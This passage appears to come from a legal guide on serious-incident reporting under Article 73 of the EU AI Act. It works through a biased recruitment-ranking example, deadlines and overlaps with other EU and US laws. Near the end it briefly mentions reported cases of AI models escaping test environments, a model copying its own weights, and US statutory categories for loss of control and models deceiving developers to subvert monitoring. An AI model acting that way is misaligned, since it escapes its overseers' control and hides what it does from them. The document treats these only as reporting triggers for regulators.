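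On the other hand, lawmakers wrote "serious" into the other three points and left it out here, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. Requiring "large scale" would also exclude grave interferences with one person's rights, such as police detaining an innocent person for two days because of a false facial recognition match. A threshold that accepted either gravity or scale would cover that detention and still exclude the wrong date of birth.

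The draft doesn't specify a threshold for how many people must be affected for an incident to count as large-scale. In its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, asks for objective criteria. It points out that other passages of the draft seem to cover single cases, and that it is unclear whether the large-scale test also applies to deployers. This matters to the employer in the example, which found about forty misranked applicants in its own logs. It can't tell whether they are a small part of a large problem, because it can't see the figures for the vendor's other customers.

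### Infringements in several countries

Some serious incidents are also a "widespread infringement", which shortens the reporting deadline. Article 3(61) defines this as an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals' interests and meets either of two tests. The first is met if it has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the provider or responsible deployer is based. The second is met if the same operator commits infringements with common features in at least three member states at the same time.

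The draft interprets collective interests as interests that a group of people share, such as public health or the functioning of democratic institutions. Equal treatment of women in recruitment is plausibly another example. If the vendor is based in Ireland and its faulty update disadvantages women in Germany and France, the first test would probably apply.

The definition of widespread infringement includes harm that is merely likely. In the Commission's view, however, Article 73 covers an infringement only if it also qualifies as a serious incident, which requires that harm of one of the four kinds has already occurred.

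### Harm to property and the environment

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage should always exceed 5% of the purchase price, but cost isn't the deciding factor. Cultural significance, effects on people's livelihoods, whether the damage is permanent, and any further effects it causes also count.

Suppose the AI safety component of a lift fails and the doors close on a €10,000 piano. The minimum for serious damage is €500, so a scratch that costs €300 to repair is not serious. Damage to a leg that costs €900 to repair exceeds the minimum, but it probably isn't serious if the piano still plays. A cracked soundboard that makes the piano unplayable would be serious.

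The purchase price is an odd measure for things people own for a long time. The floor is €2,500 for a house bought for €50,000 in 1985, but €25,000 for an identical house next door bought for €500,000 last year. The same fire damage could exceed the floor in one house and not in the other. The draft also doesn't explain how to treat inherited or donated property.

For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime, which cover protected species, habitats, water, land and air. It sets no numerical threshold. Relevant factors are the original condition of the environment and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

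### Cause, user error and foreseeable misuse

The incident or malfunction must have caused the harm. The draft uses a "but for" test, under which an incident is a cause if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without it. This only has to be probable, not certain.

An AI system can also cause a serious incident indirectly. In one of the draft's examples, a physician relies on an AI system's wrong analysis of a medical image, and the patient suffers harm. In another, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. The vendor therefore has to report a serious incident even if a human decision came between the system's output and the harm.

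The "but for" test can be hard to apply to individual applicants. In the earlier example, 450 of 3,000 women ranked in the top fifth after the faulty update. Without the deduction for career breaks, 570 would have. At least 120 of the 2,550 women outside the top fifth therefore lost their places because of the update. If the true number is close to 120, the chance that a randomly chosen woman from the 2,550 is one of them is only about 5%. She could not show that the update probably caused her to lose a place unless the vendor reran her ranking. But if the unequal treatment is unlawful, the infringement is itself the harm under point (c), and the figures for the whole group show what caused it.

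AFME finds the combination of probable and indirect causes confusing without numerical criteria. This complaint is fair for long causal chains, though such criteria would not help much when a provider has no data to calculate the probability.

The draft excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The two are difficult to tell apart. Article 3 defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, and Article 9 requires the provider to assess its risks before release. A provider that did this assessment badly will have foreseen few kinds of misuse and could then call the rest unexpected. The provider also makes the first decision on whether to report.

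The word "reasonably" should prevent this, because it refers to what a competent provider would have foreseen, regardless of what this provider wrote down. Rushed reviews and automation bias are therefore foreseeable errors. If a recruiter uses the ranking program to decide which tenants get a flat, the vendor has a much better case for calling the use unexpected. But once the vendor learns that several customers do this, it can no longer make that claim.

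The EU's Medical Device Regulation is clearer on this point because its definition of an incident expressly includes user errors that result from a device's ergonomic features. A similar sentence in the final guidance would stop providers from blaming users for errors caused by a confusing screen.

### Incidents under the OECD, NIST and ISO texts

The Commission seeks to align its approach with the OECD's where possible. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to actual harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *serious* incident involves more severe forms of these harms. An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

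Article 3(49)(c)'s treatment of rights is closer to the OECD's definition of an incident than to its definition of a serious incident, which requires a "serious violation" of human rights or a "serious breach" of the relevant legal obligations. The Commission reads the article narrowly, which brings it closer to the OECD's serious incident, and adds a further condition of large scale. The OECD also includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, while the Act covers these only if the rule breached protects a fundamental right.

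The NIST framework covers "incidents and errors" without setting a threshold. Under MANAGE 4.3, an organisation communicates them to relevant AI actors, including affected communities, and follows and documents processes for tracking, responding to and recovering from them. The employer could treat the forty misranked applicants as an incident without asking whether forty counts as large scale, but it could also decide that a low ranking isn't an error.

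ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the threshold to the organisation. Under control A.8.4, the organisation determines and documents a plan for communicating incidents to users of its AI system. Annex B suggests considering which types of incident it must communicate, how quickly, and whether it must notify an authority. A vendor that sells in the EU would have to include the Act's definition in its plan. It could also add lesser events, such as any month in which women's results fall by more than three percentage points.

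| Event | AI Act | OECD definitions | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update disadvantages 3,000 women | Probably a serious incident | Incident, probably serious | Incident or error | Depends on the plan and applicable law |
| The program misreads one CV and an applicant unlawfully loses an interview | Not serious under the draft, arguable under the Act's wording | Incident if the error violated her rights | Incident or error | Depends on the plan |
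| The vendor stops the update before any employer uses the rankings | Not a serious incident | Hazard | Not clearly defined | Depends on the plan |

Only the AI Act sets a threshold above which the law requires a report. The threshold excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused a reportable harm but didn't. The OECD's definition of a hazard is broader than a near miss. It includes an undiscovered bug that has never affected a ranking, which isn't a near miss because nothing has happened yet.

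### Early warning and the fear of too many reports

According to the European Commission, the first purpose of Article 73 is to create an early-warning system that lets authorities identify potentially harmful patterns. Critics can reasonably object that a system that waits for serious harm doesn't give early warning. If a vendor withdraws a biased update to its hiring software an hour before employers would have sent applicants 2,000 rejections, authorities could learn almost as much from the near miss as from the harm itself, because other vendors may have the same bug.

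Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that established systems for reporting adverse events in other fields cover near misses as well as actual harm. Under EU law, operators of essential services must report incidents that could significantly disrupt those services, and manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents that might have led to a death.

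The usual reply is that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. If every misclassification were reportable, the ranking program's 13.6% error rate on 7,500 applications would mean about 1,020 reports in two months from one vendor. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous duties can overwhelm a reporting system with poor data and discourage people from taking part. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms.

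This reply is a convincing argument against reporting every error, but a less convincing one against reporting near misses, which are much rarer. The withdrawn update would produce one report rather than 2,000. A threshold could limit mandatory reporting to events that would probably have become serious incidents if nobody had stepped in.

Little research exists to settle where the threshold should be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no earlier comprehensive analysis of when particular designs for such systems are appropriate. A voluntary channel for near misses would be a sensible start, but vendors have little reason to use one if they expect a report to trigger an investigation. They would need some protection, such as a promise that the authority won't use a voluntary report as the only basis for a fine.

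Article 20 of the Act also requires a provider to investigate and inform the authorities when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no harm has occurred. The vendor may therefore have to report a fault revealed by the withdrawn update if that fault is still present in the version employers are using. If the vendor has already removed the fault completely, Article 20 doesn't require a report, and the authority may never learn about it.

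For general-purpose models, what counts as a serious incident falls under a different provision. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its models' July 2026 escape from a test environment, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

### Harm that several systems cause together

Another objection concerns the phrase "an AI system". *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any agreement between the sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. In both cases, each system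 may have worked as its maker intended.

They want the final guidance to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour and that harm can build up over many events. They also call for reporting channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers, because a single provider may not see the whole problem. The Commission wants to align with the OECD's definition, which already refers to "one or more AI systems" and to a "series of events", so it would only have to follow that text.

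The Commission's causal test partly covers harms that several systems cause together, because a harm can have more than one "but for" cause. Suppose an employer uses one program to summarise CVs and another to rank the summaries. The first leaves out part-time work, the second penalises gaps, and women with part-time jobs fall to the bottom. Removing either fault would have kept the women in their places, so both faults are causes and both vendors may have to report. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also refers to interaction with other AI systems, so a vendor can't dismiss such combinations as unexpected.

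The "but for" test fails when each fault would have been enough by itself to cause the harm. Suppose two programs independently screen applicants and both reject the same women because of career breaks. Fixing one program would not change the outcome, so neither counts as a "but for" cause, even though both discriminated against the women. The Commission could close this gap by also counting an incident as a cause if it would have produced the harm on its own.

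Better guidance can't solve the whole problem, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III doesn't list fuel pricing or stock trading, so those two examples would probably remain outside the duty to report however broadly the Commission defined a cause. Extending the duty to more kinds of system would require amending the Act. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expect the guidelines to become legally binding, whereas DLA Piper describes them as advisory.

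### Four test cases

**The ranking program disadvantages women.** The March 2028 update reduces women's share of places in the top fifth at 50 employers. This is very close to the draft's example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender. With 3,000 female applicants, the scale should be large enough to count as a serious incident, and the vendor's rerun of the rankings shows that the update caused the drop.

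Whether anyone broke the law remains uncertain. A deduction for career breaks applies to men and women alike, so it would be indirect discrimination, which EU law permits if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The duty not to discriminate also falls mainly on the employers, so the vendor has to judge whether its own customers acted unlawfully, and it can hardly wait years for a court to decide. Reporting would be safer, since nobody planned the deduction and it is hard to see how it could be necessary.

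AFME proposed a similar case to the Commission, in which a vendor's recruitment software becomes biased because of an update to another company's language model. It worried that the vendor's report would duplicate procedures under employment law. But those procedures usually start with a complaint from an applicant, who doesn't know what the update did.

**A bank wrongly refuses one loan.** The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and the draft gives a wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect causation. But that example shows only that the system caused the refusal. The draft doesn't require the provider to report a single refusal, because it isn't a large-scale infringement.

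The answer changes if the refusal is part of a pattern. Another of the draft's examples is a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. The bank therefore needs to find out why the system refused the loan before treating the refusal as an isolated error. Article 73 requires nothing further if the cause was a mistyped income, but if it was the applicant's postcode, the bank should check whether the system refused other applicants for the same reason.

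Suppose a hospital's AI system classifies a patient with early sepsis as low risk. The doctor relies on this and sends him home, and the next day he is in intensive care. If the doctor would otherwise have recognised the sepsis, the system indirectly caused serious harm to the patient's health, and the case meets every element of the definition of a serious incident.

Even so, the provider probably doesn't have to report the case under the AI Act. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73(10) limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights. The provider would report the harm to the patient's health under medical device law instead. If it then found that the system regularly misses sepsis in patients with darker skin, it might have to report under the AI Act too.

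An AI system that manages an electricity grid malfunctions, and 200,000 households lose power for two days. The operator then restores the supply completely, with no permanent damage to equipment or records. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, so it doesn't meet point (b). Secondary effects could still make it a serious incident, for example if a patient at home dies when a ventilator stops or a pharmacy loses a refrigerator full of vaccines.

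The system's provider may not have to report such effects. The draft limits reports about AI systems in electricity, water and similar infrastructure to infringements of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require reports of disruptions. This would leave point (b) with very little to cover. It also fits poorly with Article 73(9), which grants the exemption where the *provider* is subject to equivalent reporting duties. The company that sold software to a grid operator may have no such duties, even though the operator does.

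The same two-day cut could be reportable for a different reason. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system decides which areas lose power when supply is short, using a proxy for household income, and systematically cuts off poorer districts. The Commission treats this as a violation of the right to non-discrimination, which restoring power doesn't undo.

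## Who reports an incident, to whom and by when

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of each member state where it occurred, and sets the deadlines for doing so. The vendor is the provider of the ranking program, so if it is in Ireland and its update harms applicants in Germany and France, it must report to the German and French authorities. When a provider doesn't know exactly where an incident happened, the European Commission's draft guidance treats the deployer's business address as the location.

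Under an exception added by the Digital Omnibus, a provider usually reports to the AI Office instead if the same company or group makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The same applies to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country, but the new rule doesn't require it to tell the authorities in the countries where people were harmed.

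### When the clock starts

A provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. If the provider finds on the third day that an update probably caused the harm, it can't wait until the fifteenth day to report. Article 73 also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

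| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, such as unlawful discrimination in several member states | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider has ten days to report a death but only two to report a wrecked substation. These limits resemble those for medical devices, where manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The shortest limit thus covers harm that may still be spreading. After a death, the provider must also report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, which is a lower threshold than reasonable likelihood.

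The Act doesn't define when a provider becomes "aware" of a serious incident. It makes more sense to start the outer time limit when the provider knows of the harm and has concrete grounds to think its system may be involved than to wait until it knows its system was the cause. A provider could argue for the later date because a serious incident is by definition one that led to harm, but the limit would then start only after the investigation had succeeded, so it would do little to hurry a slow one.

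Article 73 also leaves unclear whose awareness counts, because it refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". This could mean that the provider's time to report starts when the deployer learns of the incident, possibly before anyone has told the provider. A fairer reading is that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. The Commission's draft doesn't settle the point, since it mentions only the provider in one passage and "provider/deployer" in another.

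### The first report and the investigation

A provider that needs more time can submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later, for which Article 73 sets no deadline. The Commission published a draft template for these reports along with its draft guidance. Latham & Watkins call the template extensive and advise companies to keep their documentation up to date so that they can report promptly. Their advice is sensible, because a vendor with two days to report won't have time to work out which version of its program each customer was using.

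After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities, and the draft would require it to answer them within 24 hours.

During its investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it tells the authorities first. The draft interprets this broadly, listing software updates, hardware replacements and new settings in the components involved, as well as overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. The provider should therefore suspend routine log deletion.

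This rule requires the vendor only to inform the authorities, not to wait for their permission, so the vendor does not have to leave a discriminatory program running. It can tell them in the morning that it will remove the faulty deduction and remove it that afternoon. It should first save a copy of the faulty version so that it can rerun old rankings without touching the program its customers use.

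### What the authority does with a report

The market surveillance authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. EU market surveillance law allows it to have products that present a serious risk withdrawn or recalled. The seven days appear to run even if the first report is incomplete, so an authority may have to act on little more than a suspicion. In many cases it will probably start by asking for more information.

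If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission can therefore see incidents across countries, which no national authority can do.

Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for a breach of Article 50. However, Article 99(4) sets this maximum for a list of duties that includes the deployer's under Article 26 but not the provider's duty to report under Article 73, so a provider's fine may depend on national law. Providers supervised by the AI Office don't fall into this gap, because the Digital Omnibus allows the Office to fine them for breaching any applicable provision.

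### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26(5), if the employer has reason to think that using the program as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the program. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

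An authority may therefore hear from the employer before the vendor. This is useful, since the vendor has more to lose from a report. But it could also produce many duplicate reports. If the vendor warns its 50 customers about a discriminatory update, each of them has arguably identified a serious incident and must inform an authority within a day. The final guidance could avoid this by letting deployers rely on a report the vendor has already made.

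If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. An employer that writes to a small vendor at 5 p.m. on Friday and gets no reply could therefore be responsible for the report from 5 p.m. on Saturday.

The employer would also take over the duty to investigate, although it can't examine a program that runs on the vendor's servers. The words "with the necessary changes" should limit its duty to what it can do, such as describing the harm, preserving its own logs and suspending use. It could avoid most of this trouble by agreeing with the vendor on an emergency contact in the purchase contract.

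### Narrower duties where other EU law applies

Article 73 asks less of some providers because other EU laws already require them to report harm.

| System | What the provider reports under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Medical devices and their safety components | Only infringements of fundamental rights, to an authority the member state has chosen for this purpose |
| Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under EU law | Only infringements of fundamental rights |
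| Lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | All serious incidents, possibly in addition to a report under product law |
| Cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Nothing, because sectoral law applies instead |

The Commission's draft places financial firms in the second row if they must report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on IT risks in finance. The draft gives the example of a risk-scoring tool that infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent. The firm would still have to report this because it violates the rights to privacy and equality.

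The exception would make little difference to the ranking program, because the program's most likely harm is discrimination. Even if the vendor had equivalent duties, discrimination would remain reportable in every row except the last.

### Overlap with data protection and cybersecurity law

The same event can also trigger reports under three other EU laws. The GDPR covers personal data breaches, the NIS2 Directive covers significant incidents at organisations in important sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Reports under these laws may go to a member state's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

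| Law | Who reports what | To whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider: serious incident | Market surveillance authority, or AI Office | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report, with no fixed date |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller: personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Missing information without undue further delay |
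| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential or important entity: significant incident | CSIRT or competent authority | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours, final report within one month of the notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer: actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | CSIRT and, normally, ENISA | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident |

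The update that penalised career breaks would trigger only the AI Act's reporting deadline. It discriminated against women, but the other three laws mostly cover security failures, and in this case nobody broke into a system and no personal data leaked or disappeared.

The deadlines overlap if someone attacks the program. Suppose an intruder copies thousands of applications from the vendor's servers and changes the program so that it ranks women last. The vendor and the employers discover this at 9 a.m. on a Monday. If NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act covers the vendor, the vendor must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The vendor's AI Act report is due by the end of Wednesday if the discrimination affects several countries. The employers, who are normally the controllers of the applicants' data, have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the breach under the GDPR.

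The reports must contain different information. A CSIRT needs to know how the intruder got in, while a market surveillance authority needs to know what happened to the women's rankings. The Commission has said it will explain later how the AI Act's reporting duty interacts with the others.

The EU has no single entry point for all these reports. Manufacturers report once through a Single Reporting Platform, but only under the Cyber Resilience Act. A proposal to simplify data and cybersecurity law, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, included a single entry point for cyber and data incidents. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on this proposal. They want a national entry point in each member state instead, and an EU-level information point, as The Brussels Times reported in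 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The Council also wants longer deadlines under the GDPR and a review of which breaches companies must report, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no obligation has changed yet. The European Parliament has paused its own negotiations because of a dispute within its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Even if the proposal passes, a report about discrimination that involved no security failure would probably go through a separate channel.

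### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The Digital Omnibus postponed the sections of Chapter III that classify and regulate high-risk systems, but not Chapter IX, where Article 73 requires providers of those systems to report serious incidents. It is therefore debatable whether this duty already applies.

The argument that the reporting duty in Article 73 already applies starts with Article 113, under which the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers left Article 73 off their list of provisions to delay. They can hardly have overlooked it, because they amended Article 72 on monitoring and added a rule to Article 75 that cites Article 73 by number. A July briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that the Act's remaining provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus delayed them. The copy of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu also still gives that date.

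A practical argument also supports this reading. People can already suffer these harms, and a provider can report a death before finishing the technical documentation that the postponed sections require.

But Article 73, like Article 86, covers only high-risk systems, and the classification rules don't apply yet. The law firm Reed Smith lists the high-risk rules under Annex III among those not yet in application. Without a legal classification, a vendor can't be certain that it has a duty to report, although Annex III clearly lists recruitment.

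The grace period for older systems in Article 111(2) is a stronger argument, because it exempts their operators from the whole "Regulation", not just Chapter III. The cut-off date is 2 December 2027, so every recruitment system on sale today was on the market before it, and none can yet have changed significantly after it. Read literally, Article 73 applies today but does not yet bind any recruitment vendor.

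The Omnibus's recital on machinery asks the Commission to carry over several of the Act's requirements, including Article 73, into machinery law by 2 August 2028, to align them with the start of the high-risk rules. This also suggests that lawmakers saw incident reporting as part of the same package as the high-risk rules.

The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether Article 73 applies yet. Its draft guidance doesn't settle the question because it predates the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July overview by a privacy think tank, notes that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for some AI systems. A vendor might therefore not have known where to report an incident.

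Recruitment vendors probably have no enforceable duty to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Employers more clearly have no such duty before then, because Article 26 is in one of the postponed sections. A vendor that discovers serious harm now would still be wise to inform an authority voluntarily, since the legal question is open and other laws, such as those on discrimination and product safety, already apply.

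### Incident communication under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Under the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, organisations are also expected to communicate about incidents, but they largely decide whom to tell and when. Neither framework designates an authority to receive reports or sets a deadline in days.

Under GOVERN 4.3 of the NIST framework, an organisation has practices that enable it to test AI, identify incidents and share information. Under MANAGE 4.3, it should also tell affected communities about an incident. This goes beyond Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires reports to authorities but not to the applicants. An employer that followed MANAGE 4.3 would write to the women whom the faulty update had disadvantaged.

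ISO/IEC 42001 covers incident reporting in several provisions. Control A.3.3 calls for a process through which people can report concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. An engineer who suspects that an update is biased could use it without first persuading her manager. Control A.8.3 calls for a separate reporting channel for outsiders, and A.8.4 calls for a plan for communicating incidents to users.

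Clause 10.2 applies when the organisation fails to meet a requirement of the standard or its own management system. The organisation must correct the problem, deal with the consequences, consider whether it needs to remove the cause, check whether its action worked, and keep records of this process. The process resembles the investigation under Article 73, but the clause doesn't prohibit the vendor from changing the program before an outsider has examined it.

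An auditor can still object if the vendor's ISO plan promises to warn customers within 24 hours and the vendor takes a week. The auditor has much weaker grounds to object if the plan promises only to warn them "in due course".

### The ranking program in 2028

Suppose the vendor is based in Ireland, first sells its program in January 2028 and has customers in Germany and France. The update of 1 March starts deducting points for career breaks. This time an applicant complains in April, well before any authority starts an inquiry. The NIST and ISO columns apply only if both companies have adopted those frameworks.

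| Date in 2028 | Event | AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 27 April | A rejected applicant tells the employer that her career break may have counted against her | No report yet | A process for complaints (MEASURE 3.3) | A channel for complaints (A.8.3) |
| Wednesday 3 May | The employer finds that 9 of 60 women and 21 of 90 men reached the top fifth, and tells the vendor | Inform the vendor where relevant, and also suspend use and tell the authority if there is reason to suspect a risk | Communicate the problem to relevant AI actors (MANAGE 4.3) | Whatever the employer's own procedures prescribe |
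| Tuesday 9 May | The vendor finds the same gap among 7,500 applicants across its customers, and its logs point to the deduction | The duty to report immediately begins, with an outer limit of two days | Track the incident and inform those affected (MANAGE 4.3) | Inform customers according to the plan (A.8.4) |
| Thursday 11 May | The vendor sends a first report to the German and French authorities, announces the correction and then removes the deduction | Last day for the first report | No report to an authority | No report to an authority, unless the plan includes legal duties |
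| Thursday 18 May | The authorities have had the report for seven days | Last day for them to take appropriate measures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Friday 16 June | The vendor sends the complete report, including the rerun rankings | Complete report, with no fixed date | Document the response and recovery (MANAGE 4.3) | Check that the correction worked and keep records (clause 10.2) |

The two-day limit applies because the update probably caused a widespread infringement. If all the affected applicants had been in Ireland, the vendor would have had at most 15 days to report, ending on 24 May. Under the EU's general rules on time limits, the day the vendor becomes aware of the incident doesn't count.

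The hardest date to judge is 3 May. The employer has seen a gap that could still be due to chance, so it probably hasn't "identified" a serious incident. But it may have reason to suspect a risk, in which case it must stop using the program and inform the authority. If someone later decided that the employer was already aware of a serious incident on 3 May, and that its awareness started the vendor's two-day reporting period, that period would have ended on 5 May. The vendor would have missed the deadline before it had compared its customers' figures.

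The vendor can meet the 11 May deadline only because it has the logs and knows which customers to compare. Its first report could be quite short, giving the program's version, the dates, the countries, the difference between women's and men's results, the suspected cause and the planned correction. The vendor can leave the rerun until the complete report.

If the vendor had first sold the program in March 2027, its duty to report would depend on whether the March 2028 update was a significant change in design. A new rule that visibly shifts the rankings is arguably such a change, so the faulty update could bring the program under the Act. If the update was not a significant change, nobody would have had to report anything under the AI Act on any of these dates.

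Even under the full rules, the AI Act's reporting duties don't require either company to tell the 3,000 women what happened. The applicant who complained may get an explanation if she requests one under Article 86. The others have no particular reason to ask, and by 16 June employers will probably have filled many of the jobs.

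## Incident reporting for general-purpose AI models

Article 73 doesn't apply to the company whose language model the vendor built into its ranking program, because that company provides a model and not a high-risk system. The company has a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c) if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It must keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, reproduces the wording of this duty.

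Suppose the deduction for career breaks came from an update to the language model rather than from the vendor's own code. The vendor would still report to the German and French authorities, since it is responsible for the whole program. The model's provider might also have to report to the AI Office, which could then ask whether other recruitment tools built on the same model had the same fault, something the vendor cannot check.

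Article 55 sets no number of days for reporting a serious incident and does not define the term. It relies on Article 3(49), which requires an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of four kinds of harm. This definition fits models imperfectly. If someone steals a model's weights (the learned values that make it work), no system has malfunctioned and perhaps nobody has been harmed yet, but the theft could still be very dangerous because the thief could run the model without the provider's safeguards.

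### Deadlines and report contents in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for complying with this provision. Under Commitment 9, the deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report under the Code | Limit under Article 73, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
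| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No such category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

The main addition is the five-day category, which covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, including cases where the model copies its own weights to another computer. The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which is clearer than the starting point in Article 73.

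The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns found in the provider's monitoring. The provider keeps the documentation for at least five years.

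For example, if a provider learns on 3 February 2027 that its model was involved in a cyberattack, the first report is due by 8 February and the first two updates by 8 March and 5 April. If the provider resolves the incident on 10 April, it has until 9 June to send the final report. It could delay the final report by treating the incident as unresolved, but it would then have to keep sending updates. Article 73 has no such schedule for follow-up reports.

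In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, separate from its draft template for high-risk systems. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code contains the same assurance. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, considers it important because without it a provider with an ambiguous case would have every reason to argue that the incident falls below the threshold. The assurance doesn't stop the AI Office from using the facts in a report to investigate the company that sent it.

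Hennis also points out that the Code uses near misses, which the Act never mentions. Under Measure 2.1, signatories draw on information about serious incidents and near misses when they identify systemic risks. Either can also require them to reassess their safety framework (Measure 1.3) or update the model report, which describes a model's risks to the AI Office (Measure 7.6). Signatories don't have to report a near miss separately. It reaches the AI Office only if the provider considers it significant enough to change one of these documents, or as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident.

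### "Critical safety incidents" in three American states

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Three US states have since passed laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover developers of "frontier" models. California sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that no US federal law clearly requires companies to tell anyone when an AI agent breaks out of a test.

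The three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. It has four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
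- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

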